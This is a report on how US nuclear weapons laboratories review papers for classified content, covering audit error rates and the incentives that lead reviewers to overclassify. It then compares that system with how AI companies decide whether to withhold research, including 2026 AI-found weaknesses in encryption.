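The clearest lifelong duty applies to people the Department of Energy sponsored for access to classified intelligence. The department's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* requires them to submit any private work that a well-informed person might think contains or draws on that intelligence. The rule covers novels, résumés and social media posts, but not a book about gardening. The department accepts only complete, final texts and tells authors to allow up to 30 days for review, or up to 90 for long works. Other agencies may also need to see the text. An author has 60 days to appeal a refusal.

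Current staff have far more to lose. Possible sanctions under the Code of Federal Regulations include reprimand, suspension and dismissal, which a laboratory can impose without going to court. It can also suspend a clearance or end access to secret programmes, as Los Alamos did with Doyle, and an employee who loses access may lose the work that pays their salary.

None of this works on a retired professor who no longer has a clearance. The government can sue or prosecute, but it would then have to defend the classification in public, as it had to in 1979. Wellerstein thought Ford could technically face charges under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, but he expected none because a trial would embarrass the department and probably release more of the information it wanted to protect. Broad reported that former insiders have revealed many nuclear secrets in books, talks and television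 programmes over the decades and have rarely faced consequences.

The department therefore depends largely on former employees' willingness to cooperate, and Ford's experience gives them little reason to ask for a review. He told Broad he wondered what would have happened if he had never submitted the manuscript. He would at least have avoided a written order to cut it, which the government could have used against him in court.

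## How often reviewers make mistakes

The reviewers who told Kenneth Ford to cut a tenth of his book were probably following their guide, so if the cuts protected nothing, the guide was at fault. A reviewer makes a mistake by departing from the guide, for instance by missing a secret or withholding a fact the guide lists as unclassified. An overbroad rule does harm even when reviewers apply it correctly, because it keeps secret information that could safely be public. Auditors have measured only reviewers' mistakes, and have found that Department of Energy classifiers seldom give a document the wrong level or category but often make smaller errors in marking it.

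### The inspections of 2000 to 2005

The largest set of figures comes from the department's own inspectors. Between 2000 and 2005, teams from the Office of Classification and its predecessors carried out 34 inspections of laboratories, factories and offices, and checked 12,170 documents. They found 20 misclassified, or about one in 600, according to GAO's 2006 analysis of the results. In 25 of the inspections they found no errors.

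Inspectors found ten errors in 1,032 documents at the weapons laboratories, a rate of about 1%, which was roughly eleven times that of the other sites. They found five errors in 449 documents at Los Alamos, three in 222 at Livermore and two in 361 at Sandia's two main sites. The laboratories supplied only 8% of the documents but half of the errors. Their documents are presumably harder to judge than those of an administrative office. The inspectors may also have been better at finding mistakes there. At Los Alamos the team included someone with experience of weapon design and could choose documents from any vault or library.

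In the May 2005 inspection at Los Alamos, four of 314 classified documents had the wrong level or category, with some overclassified and others underclassified. Of 135 new documents marked unclassified, one, in the laboratory's technical library, contained classified information about nuclear weapons. The team also looked at nearly 6,500 pages on the laboratory's public website and pages linked to it, and GAO mentions no errors there.

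The unclassified documents are the most relevant to publication, since a secret in one could easily reach the public. At Sandia's New Mexico site, the inspectors seem to have checked only unclassified documents, and two of the 174 contained classified information. Adding the Los Alamos figures gives three in 309, or about 1%. If these had been random samples, the true rate could plausibly have been between 0.2% and 2.8%. The rate for published papers may well be lower, because a paper in a classified subject area gets a second review that many internal documents do not.

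However, the samples were not random, because the department has no complete list of its classified documents to draw from. At an NNSA office in Albuquerque, local officials picked out documents, and the inspectors chose from those and found no errors in the 840 they reviewed. At Los Alamos, the inspectors agreed not to ask for the two most sensitive kinds of document, which describe how nuclear weapons can be controlled and detonated. The teams did not explain in their inspection reports how they had chosen documents. GAO did not check any documents itself, because the necessary expertise was not available outside the department.

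The inspectors also had little time. A team of three to ten people usually spent two to five days at a site. The Los Alamos team checked 16,454 pages, so even ten people working for five days would each have had to check more than 300 pages a day. At that speed they could have noticed a wrong marking or an obviously secret number, but they would probably have missed some secrets that a reader has to infer.

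Inspectors can be wrong too. They reported two misclassified documents at the Kansas City Plant, which makes weapon components. The plant appealed, and the Office of Classification agreed that both had been classified correctly. GAO's total of 20 excludes these two documents.

### The inspector general's reviews

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general across the government to examine how their agencies classify information. The result for the Department of Energy was the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2014). Inspectors checked 231 documents and emails from headquarters, the Nevada Field Office and Sandia, and found errors in 151 of them, or 65%. Only five were over- or underclassified:

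- One email carried a classified marking but contained nothing secret.
- Three emails carried unclassified markings but had classified files attached.
- One document marked as Secret National Security Information contained Formerly Restricted Data. The marking wrongly made it subject to automatic declassification.

A senior official defended how the three emails were marked, saying that the messages themselves were unclassified and that a warning about the attachments was enough. The inspectors replied that federal rules require an email's marking to take account of its attachments. If the official was right, the number of misclassified items falls to two, or less than 1%.

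The other 146 errors concerned the rest of the marking. In 69 cases, the instructions on when to declassify the information were wrong. Another 57 items lacked the markings that show which paragraphs are classified, and 20 lacked the block of text that identifies the classifier and the guidance used. A wrong date could release a secret too early, and missing paragraph markings make it harder to share the unclassified parts of a document. But these errors have little bearing on whether a scientist may publish a paper.

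Inspectors returned to the same three places for the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2017). By then the Office of Classification had divided errors into three grades:

- **Critical:** the error could expose a document to people without the right clearance. Underclassification is the main example.
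- **Major:** the error substantially affects how people protect the document. Overclassification is the main example.
- **Marking:** the error is formal or procedural and does not substantially affect protection.

Of 232 documents and emails, none had a critical error, 17 had a major error and 153 had only marking errors. The major errors included both overclassification and wrong declassification instructions, and the inspectors did not give separate figures. At most 7.3% of the items were therefore overclassified, and the share may have been much lower.

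Some later reports from the same office each dealt with a single allegation, so they give no error rate. One, from 2022, covered the unauthorised reviewer at Los Alamos. Another found no evidence that anyone had disclosed classified information at an unclassified NNSA meeting in September 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE watchdog finds no classified information leaked during 2022 NNSA meeting* (2023).

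### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | Items checked | Wrong level or category | Other marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, all sites | 12,170 | 20 (0.16%) | Not reported |
| GAO, weapons laboratories only | 1,032 | 10 (1.0%) | Not reported |
| DOE Office of Inspector General, 2014 | 231 | 5 (2.2%) | 146 (63%) |
| DOE Office of Inspector General, 2017 | 232 | At most 17 (7.3%) | At least 153 (66%) |

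Most of the gap between 0.16% and 65% comes from different definitions of an error. GAO's figure covers documents with the wrong level or category, while the inspector general's headline figure in 2014 also covers a missing line in a classification block. The definitions changed again before 2017, and under the later ones, the 69 wrong declassification instructions in the 2014 sample would count as major errors. Adding the one overclassified email gives 70 major errors, or 30% of the sample, compared with 7% in 2017. Classification therefore became more accurate by this measure, although the table seems to show the opposite.

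The inspector general also left out Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which make up most of what the department classifies. Documents in those categories carry no declassification date and do not need paragraph markings. Errors in declassification dates and paragraph markings made up 126 of the 151 errors that inspectors found in 2014, so a similar check of weapon design reports would almost certainly have found far fewer errors. It might also have found more serious ones, because weapon design is harder to judge. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Los Alamos reviews a paper on plutonium.

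A bigger limitation is that the 2017 sample consisted only of documents that someone had already classified. Inspectors could discover that a Secret document should have been Top Secret, but they could not find classified information in a paper that a reviewer had passed as unclassified. Their finding of no underclassification is therefore almost irrelevant to publication. Even for classified documents it is not conclusive, since a random sample of 232 could contain no such errors if the true rate were 1%.

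Error rates also depend on how many of the documents are easy. Many classification decisions probably are, since even the unauthorised reviewer at Los Alamos marked all five documents correctly, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The average error rate across thousands of mostly routine documents can be low even if reviewers often misjudge the few difficult ones.

Mistakes also tend to come in groups. Many of the marking errors in 2017 occurred at one site whose staff used a template based on an incorrect example in the department's own marking guide. At Los Alamos, one poorly distributed bulletin led to four misclassifications. A laboratory could have a very low error rate for years and then make the same serious mistake repeatedly because of one missing document.

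### What the audits leave out

All these auditors judged correctness by existing guidance. The teams that inspected sites before October 2005 came from the office that writes the guides. They were well placed to explain what a topic meant, but their job did not include asking whether the guides should contain it.

The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) did ask. The council advises the government on science, and its committee concluded that the department had "erred on the side of caution" in deciding what to keep secret. The committee gave several examples of information that the department should consider releasing or controlling less tightly:

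- **The explosive yields of nuclear tests after 1962.** These would be very unlikely to help anyone design a weapon, and scientists could use them to calibrate the seismic networks that detect foreign tests.
- **The size of the stockpiles of weapons and nuclear material.** The totals were so far beyond the ambitions of any new nuclear state that knowing them exactly would not influence its plans.
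- **Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information.** The committee had seen no persuasive reason to keep this category. It also pointed out an oddity in the law. Information belongs in the category only if its release would have a "significant" adverse effect, whereas Confidential information need only cause "damage". Read literally, the unclassified category could be the more sensitive of the two.

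While such rules were in force, a reviewer who removed the yield of a 1970 test from a history paper was correct, and an auditor would have recorded no error.

The committee did not think every rule was too broad. It warned that old and simple weapon designs needed more protection after the Cold War than before, because a less advanced country or a terrorist group might have a use for designs that the Soviet Union did not need. The committee's examples show that some rules deserved reconsideration, but we cannot tell from them what share of all topics were too broad.

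The Department of Energy has rarely reviewed its classification rules from scratch. It described its *Classification Policy Study* (1993) as the first fundamental review of classification policy for nuclear weapons in over 45 years. The department began a larger review in 1995, and the many declassifications that followed suggest that much of what classifiers had correctly withheld until then did not need to be secret. Its 2022 review of its guidance on National Security Information proposed no shorter periods of secrecy. This may be because the topics were already narrow enough, or because officials seldom find their own rules too strict.

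The audits also do not count papers that review delayed or weakened, or that scientists never wrote. If an author removes the most interesting measurement to get a paper approved, the published version contains no error. A physicist who expects trouble may choose another subject and leave no record of the decision. Individual examples of the harm include the Livermore laser fusion results, which waited more than a decade for publication. The 1995 and 1996 Los Alamos review of old declassified reports approved nearly all of them, but it does not show how often reviewers spoil or block a new paper.

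The National Research Council committee cited the department's estimate that classification directly cost nearly $100 million a year. The committee thought the indirect costs, in lost productivity and public accountability, were probably several times larger but very difficult to quantify. This informed guess covered the whole system of secrecy, and the review of papers is a small part of that system.

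The laboratories could measure some of these harms by comparing submitted papers with the released versions, or by giving a sample of rejected papers to new reviewers who did not know the first decision. The second method would also show how often two qualified people agree. None of the three audits measured how often reviewers agree, although disagreement was central to the Doyle case.

### What reviewers risk

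Los Alamos's rules allow it to punish classifiers for overclassifying as well as underclassifying. Sinkula's handbook warns that intentional or negligent misclassification, including marking a Confidential document Secret, can bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties. Classifiers who show gross negligence or carelessness lose their authority. But the laboratory rarely issues a security infraction for an honest mistake, and never does so when the Classification Office has merely overruled a classifier's interpretation of a broadly worded topic.

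Few scientists would volunteer as classifiers without that protection, but it also makes an overcautious reviewer hard to correct. A reviewer who always chooses the stricter of two reasonable readings breaks no rule, and an auditor may well accept every decision.

Critics argue that a reviewer has much more to lose from a leak than from a needless refusal. Investigators can look up who approved a paper that revealed a secret. If a reviewer blocks a harmless paper, usually only the author complains. The National Research Council committee argued that the possibly irreversible effects of a mistaken release reinforced a tendency to overclassify. It also blamed a culture that emphasised the drawbacks of openness and gave little attention to those of secrecy. Herbert Lin adds in *Reducing National Security Overclassification* (2014) that classifiers and their agencies pay nothing when they classify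 information. He also suggests that many security officials would admit overclassification is widespread but believe it seldom happens in their own office.

Lin's argument applies only partly to the laboratories. A laboratory that blocks too many papers will find it harder to recruit scientists, and the derivative classifier a Los Alamos author chooses may also want the paper to succeed. The argument is stronger for the Classification Office, whose analysts gain little from a publication and may be held responsible for a leak.

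Several facts about the department support the critics. Its grading system treats underclassification as critical and overclassification as only major. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported in 2014 that one NNSA site had examined only unclassified documents in its annual check of classification decisions. The check could therefore find classified information that reviewers had missed, but not documents they had classified needlessly, until the Office of Classification noticed and the site changed its sample. At another site, the classified email system automatically marked every message Secret Restricted Data. The inspectors found no message that had been overclassified as a result, but a sender who left the marking unchanged was unlikely to get into trouble.

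The error counts offer much less support for the claim that reviewers lean towards secrecy. If fear made reviewers classify more than their guides required, auditors should have found many overclassified documents. They found one among 231 items in 2014 and at most 17 among 232 in 2017. At the weapons laboratories, at least three of the ten errors GAO counted were secrets in documents marked unclassified. Fear of leaks may have less influence than critics suppose, or it may act mainly where these audits could not detect it, in the choice between two reasonable readings of a guide, the wording of new topics and the caution of authors. The National Research Council committee based its case on how the system works and gave no error rates, so the claim is plausible but largely untested.

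Evidence from the rest of the government is also mixed. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), by the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), compares reviews of 13 agencies, including the Department of Energy. Five of the 13 inspectors general found instances of overclassification in 2013, and three still found them in 2016. None reported that an agency had punished anyone for a wrong classification decision. This casts some doubt on the idea that classifiers have good reason to fear formal penalties, although a security investigation can be unpleasant even if it ends without one. They also found no case of an agency rewarding an employee for accurate classification, though the 2010 law allows such rewards.

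The National Research Council committee had recommended such rewards in 1995. It wanted the department to include openness in the performance measures for its staff and contractors, and to publish its reasons for keeping each category of information secret. It also wanted judges to have clear authority to review nuclear classification. Someone who requests a document under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a court to review whether National Security Information in it is properly classified. The committee was unsure whether courts could also review Restricted Data, and saw no reason to treat nuclear information differently. It did not expect court review to change too much, because judges usually lack the expertise to contradict the agency and defer to it.

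Challenges from employees are therefore the main check on needless refusals. In 2014 department officials told the inspector general's staff that such challenges were infrequent. This may be because most decisions are sound, or because employees did not know all their options for contesting them. Of the 37 derivative classifiers the inspectors interviewed, 12 did not know the rules for taking a formal challenge beyond their own site, so they might have told an author only about the local Classification Officer. The department has since added training on challenges.

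## What AI companies could take from the laboratories' review

AI companies, like the weapons laboratories, employ scientists who want to publish and who sometimes find things that could help other people do harm. In a hazard review, a company checks whether publishing its own AI research could cause harm. No leading company appears to have published rules for such a review as detailed as the Department of Energy's regulation or Sinkula's handbook. Outsiders have to rely on short policy statements, individual decisions and employees' complaints to work out how the companies decide what to publish.

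### Three reasons for withholding research

A company might hold back a paper because it could help someone do harm or help a competitor, or because it would make the company look bad. Only possible harm is a matter for hazard review, but companies rarely say which reason applied.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules by April 2025, when the Financial Times described them. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article, which mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth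 publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the "transformer papers", Google's earlier research on the design behind modern language models.

A six-month embargo like this protects a commercial lead, but it would be an odd response to a dangerous finding, which would not normally become safe in that time. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, which sounds like reputation control. They said it had also held back work on weaknesses in the models of its competitor OpenAI. DeepMind could in principle have done this for safety, since a published flaw can help attackers, but it could then have warned OpenAI and published once the flaw was fixed.

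At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the dispute was about economic research. In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

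OpenAI has not suppressed all bad news. In August 2026 it published a report that included two unfavorable findings, which Fortune (2026) found well inside: companies' use of AI did not correlate with their revenue per employee, and business use had stopped growing in late 2025. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own research. Still, a company that chooses what to publish can also choose how visible to make it. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, argues that OpenAI has become the "editorial board" for data that its users produce. Whatever OpenAI's motives, hazard review could not justify withholding these findings, because data on job losses does not help anyone carry out an attack.

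Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written policy of generally not publishing "capabilities" research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks of any kind. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), still on the company's website, says the reason is that Anthropic does not want to speed up progress. The company does publish much of its research on making AI safe. Withholding capabilities research also keeps useful techniques from competitors, so outsiders cannot tell from the results whether safety or competition matters more. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of selling access, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere. It probably lost customers by doing so, and it gives up much less by keeping capabilities research private.

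A company could separate its motives for withholding a paper by asking whether it would still do so if it had no competitors and the results were flattering. The weapons laboratories' procedures similarly treat patents, a sponsor's interests and classified information as separate questions, and the laboratories mark a partner's commercial secrets differently from a weapon design.

### AI-found weaknesses in encryption

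The clearest hazard decisions of 2026 concerned encryption, which protects data by making anyone without the key solve a very hard mathematical problem. Companies tested whether their models could find easier solutions and handled the results differently.

| Finding | Practical danger | What the company released |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme (Anthropic, July) | Little, since HAWK was still a candidate standard | Full details and working code |
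| Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys (Google DeepMind, November) | Limited to an outdated key size | An announcement of two attacks |
| Quantum attack on some lattice problems (Anthropic, November) | None at present | The mathematical papers |
| Weaknesses in some encryption now in use (Anthropic and OpenAI, December) | Not immediate, according to the companies | The fact that the weaknesses exist |

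In June, Anthropic told the designers of the HAWK scheme about an attack on it, asked academics to check the result, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry. It then published the attack and notified the public mailing list of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chooses US encryption standards. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

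The lattice result looked more alarming because it affected the mathematics behind some of NIST's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic gave it to outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing it. Their assessment, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the attack needs far more computation than the best ones already known. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the weakest version of the standards. The group recommended that everyone continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

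The weaknesses that the companies withheld are in encryption that people already rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

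By then rumours had been spreading for a week. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA, a standard form of encryption. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected systems or said how badly the weaknesses affected them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire speculation.

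The Army had a similar problem in August 1945, when everyone knew about the atomic bomb and thousands of people knew something about how it worked. It published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. Officials thought the Soviet Union could easily learn most of the contents anyway, and that a single account would show journalists and former employees the limits of what they could say. The companies' statement partly served this purpose by identifying standards that were safe, but it came after the rumours.

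AI companies could also prove that a result exists without revealing it, using a mathematical technique called a "zero-knowledge proof". This could have let outside cryptographers confirm a claim about a weakness without learning the method. But Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that when Google kept a quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse, the secrecy backfired.

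The government had also been involved for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that their models were progressing faster than expected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. All three did, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carried a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and demanding a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

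### Published comparisons with nuclear secrecy

Debate about withholding AI research goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but did not release the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November.

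*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that both sides of that debate relied too much on the comparison with software flaws. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can write a fix in weeks and distribute it over the internet. The paper suggests asking more generally whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

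Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain only if they learn something new from the paper, an effective defence exists and they can put it in place at a reasonable cost. How much each side gains also depends on what the researchers release. A paper describing a general insight mainly helps experts, while working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

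Nuclear research is their example of knowledge that favours attackers. Publishing details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped more countries build bombs, but it would not have helped anyone build better bunkers. They tentatively place AI research between nuclear research and research on software flaws. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and it is hard to stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

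Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, nobody holds anything back. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their framework deals only with security, so a paper that slightly helps attackers might still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

In *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, the abstract of a talk to physicists, the historian Alex Wellerstein proposed to draw lessons from nuclear secrecy for controlling information about other technologies that might threaten human survival. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he said that one reason information stays secret is that a classification guide requires it. A company that writes a guide would therefore need a way to change it.

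Other comparisons concern different parts of the nuclear system. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers wartime Los Alamos as a model for protecting advanced AI from theft, and describes the separated working groups and monitored communications that security there required. Theft is a different problem from publication, because a company that reviews every paper carefully can still lose its secrets to a spy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the nuclear comparison altogether.

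### The laboratories' review, feature by feature

None of these authors compares a company's hazard review in detail with the laboratories' release review. The comparison below is this report's own, including its judgements about what would need a law.

| Feature | At the laboratories | What a company could do alone | What would need a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guides | Government-approved lists of secret topics | Write its own and publish most of them | Making all companies use the same guides |
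| Trained reviewers | Tested specialists with limited subjects | Train and test its own | Independent licensing of reviewers |
| Exempt subjects | Fields that skip classification review | List fields that skip hazard review | Nothing |
| Appeal beyond the employer | Headquarters and, for some secrets, an interagency panel | Agree to accept an outside panel's rulings | A right that the company cannot withdraw |
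| Outside audit | Inspectors general and GAO | Hire an auditor | Guaranteed access and public results |
| Ban on hiding embarrassment | Executive order and regulation | Adopt the same rule | Penalties, or a duty to publish |
| Later release | Declassification, sometimes on a set date | Set a date to reconsider each refusal | Release against the company's wishes |

Contracts could partly substitute for a law. The Department of Energy binds the companies that run its laboratories largely through their contracts, and the government could include similar conditions when it buys from AI companies, though a company could refuse the contract.

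**Written guides** would probably bring the largest improvement for the least effort. By the reported account, DeepMind's authors have to persuade colleagues that a paper deserves publication. At a weapons laboratory, a reviewer who wants to classify a paper has to find a topic in a guide that covers it. A company's guide to cryptography might begin like this invented example:

| Topic | Information | Decision |
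|---|---|---|
| 1 | That an encryption system resisted attack, and how hard the company tried | Publish |
| 2 | An attack on a system that nobody has adopted | Publish after warning its designers |
| 3 | The fact that a widely used system is weaker than experts thought | Warn those who maintain it, then publish by a set date |
| 4 | The method of an affordable attack on a widely used system | Withhold and reconsider every six months |

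Anthropic's handling of HAWK fits topic 2, and the December statement roughly fits topics 3 and 4, though it set no date for naming the affected systems. So the companies may already be following a rule that they could write down. The lattice attack is harder to place, because the guide does not specify whether to judge an attack as it is or as it may become. The attack affects standards that organisations are starting to adopt but is nowhere near affordable, so topic 4 would allow publication. But CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. Two careful reviewers could disagree, as they do over broad topics at the laboratories, but the company would then know which sentence of the guide to fix.

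The laboratories' experience suggests that AI companies should make sure their reviewers have the current guide and that the guide is not too broad. In the Doyle case, a whole office of reviewers lacked the document that applied. The review of Kenneth Ford's memoir showed that reviewers can follow an overbroad guide correctly and still demand pointless cuts.

**Trained reviewers** need to know the field and have some independence. Los Alamos does not let an author's line manager serve as the derivative classifier. A company could similarly bar anyone responsible for selling a product from deciding that a paper about it is hazardous. Unlike the laboratories, companies can also consult outside experts who have no security clearance. CIRG has 21 members from universities such as MIT and Stanford, and Anthropic could send several of them its lattice results.

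**Exempting some subjects from review** would save time and expose bad reasons for delay. A company might exempt economics papers unless they reveal details of its customers' security. If a manager then held up a paper on job losses, the company could not describe the delay as a safety measure. Exempting safety research would be riskier, because a method for understanding a model may also help make it more capable. The Los Alamos version depends on clear exclusions, and the hardest one for authors to apply concerns uses they may not know about. An AI company could reduce this problem by letting its authors read the whole guide.

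**An appeal beyond the employer** matters most when an author suspects that a manager has mixed motives. Brundage and Cunningham could leave OpenAI, but that did not require anyone to reconsider a paper. A company could appoint a small outside panel, show it the disputed research in confidence and promise to follow its decision. Doyle's experience suggests giving the panel authority over retaliation as well as publication, because none of the offices he turned to could deal with both. Because the panel would be voluntary, the company could abolish it after losing an important case.

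**An outside audit** should cover refused papers as well as published ones. The laboratories' auditors learned little about papers that review had delayed or weakened. An AI company's auditor could learn more by having new reviewers judge a sample of refused papers blind. A company can hire an auditor right away, but it chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can keep the report private.

**A ban on hiding embarrassment** is easy to adopt but hard to enforce. The government's ban depends on an official's purpose, which Doyle had no good way to prove. A company could get around a ban even more easily, because it can usually say that it withheld a paper for commercial reasons, and no general law requires it to publish research. Recording the reason for each refusal at the time would help an auditor notice if the company seemed to cite hazards only when a paper was unflattering.

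A law could go further and require companies to disclose some kinds of results. Saunders compares selective publication by AI companies to the drug industry, which for decades did not publish failed clinical trials. In 2007 Congress required drug companies to register many trials publicly and report their results. AI companies could likewise register studies of their products' safety or social effects when the studies begin. Outsiders would then know that a result existed even if a company had a good reason to withhold the details.

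**Later release** is where DeepMind's reported embargo compares best with nuclear secrecy, because the embargo ends after six months, while Restricted Data has no end date. A natural time to reconsider withholding the encryption weaknesses is after most users have switched to post-quantum systems. Automatic release at that point could be a mistake, because a spy agency might use the method to read old encrypted messages it had stored. The company should also record why it withheld each result and who can release it. Los Alamos librarians once spent about a year working out what old restrictive markings meant.

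The NSA's reported proposals for security clearances and a first look at findings resemble a different part of the laboratories' system, the restrictions on weapons scientists. Public accounts of the proposals mention no written guide, right of appeal or ban on withholding work to avoid embarrassment. VandeHei compared the NSA's checks on unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the cooperation over encryption was sensible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

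The legal basis for these proposals is also unclear. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, and no similar law makes a mathematical discovery "born secret". Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Keith Brueckner faced a similar threat in 1969, when officials ordered him to stop his research on laser fusion.

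### Objections to the comparison

**AI hazards have no agreed boundary.** The Atomic Energy Act lists three subjects, all connected with nuclear weapons or material. AI is a general method, and one paper might affect medicine, fraud and warfare. AI Frontiers' article on non-proliferation argues that a nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Anthropic's own categories are blurred too. It counts training a model on people's ratings of its answers as safety research, but acknowledges that the technique also has economic value and that people in the field dispute whether it "really" was safety research.

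One reply is that the nuclear boundary was not obvious either. Richard Tolman's committee had to work it out after the war, and some research on metals under pressure still falls close to it. A company also does not need to define every AI hazard, because it can write separate guides for subjects such as encryption or dangerous viruses. This is close to the sector-by-sector approach that AI Frontiers prefers. The reply is convincing for those subjects but much weaker for general capabilities research, where the harm depends on what other people later build and a guide might cover almost everything or almost nothing.

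**Secrecy may be the only barrier.** A country with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so nuclear secrecy has never been the only barrier to building a bomb. Someone with a practical method for breaking encryption might need only computers to use it. A leak of that method could therefore do more damage than most leaks of nuclear information, and other researchers could rediscover it without a factory or a test site. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert whom Reuters quoted in the Geo News article, said "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot.

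A lack of computing power may delay rivals, though by months rather than the decades that a lack of nuclear materials has delayed some countries. The companies told officials that breaking encryption might take a great deal of computing power, and few organisations can train the most advanced models. Even a short delay is useful if defenders can act quickly enough. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, a Chinese laboratory could match what Anthropic knew in October 2026 by about January 2027, before most organisations would be ready. The estimate is rough and concerns general ability, but it suggests that companies should use any period of secrecy to help defenders and should not count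 on it lasting.

**Publication may help defenders more than attackers.** This is the main argument for openness in cryptography, where people trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who warned that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

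Castro and Goldwasser have a strong case against stopping the research, but that does not mean companies should publish every method at once. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the weaknesses announced in December fall between a software flaw and a bomb design. A defence exists, because the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, but replacing encryption throughout the economy takes years. Defenders need to know that they should switch, but most of them gain little from knowing the method of attack. The December warning prompted Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their plans, but it named no system, so defenders could not tell which products to replace first.

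Some information helps defenders and gives attackers very little. CIRG asked the companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. A report that a capable model had failed to break a system would help engineers choose what to rely on. Attackers could also use it to avoid wasting time on that system, but that seems a minor drawback. Nuclear guides contain little information of this kind, because a list of bomb designs that do not work would save a new weapons programme a lot of trouble.

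**AI companies can profit from secrecy.** A laboratory contractor earns little by classifying a paper, and the government decides what is secret. An AI company writes its own rules, and it can cite a hazard to justify keeping a valuable technique from rivals or withholding evidence that its product does harm. Even when the hazard is a good reason for secrecy, outsiders lose what Shevlane and Dafoe point out they need to hold AI laboratories accountable, which is some view of what the laboratories are working on.

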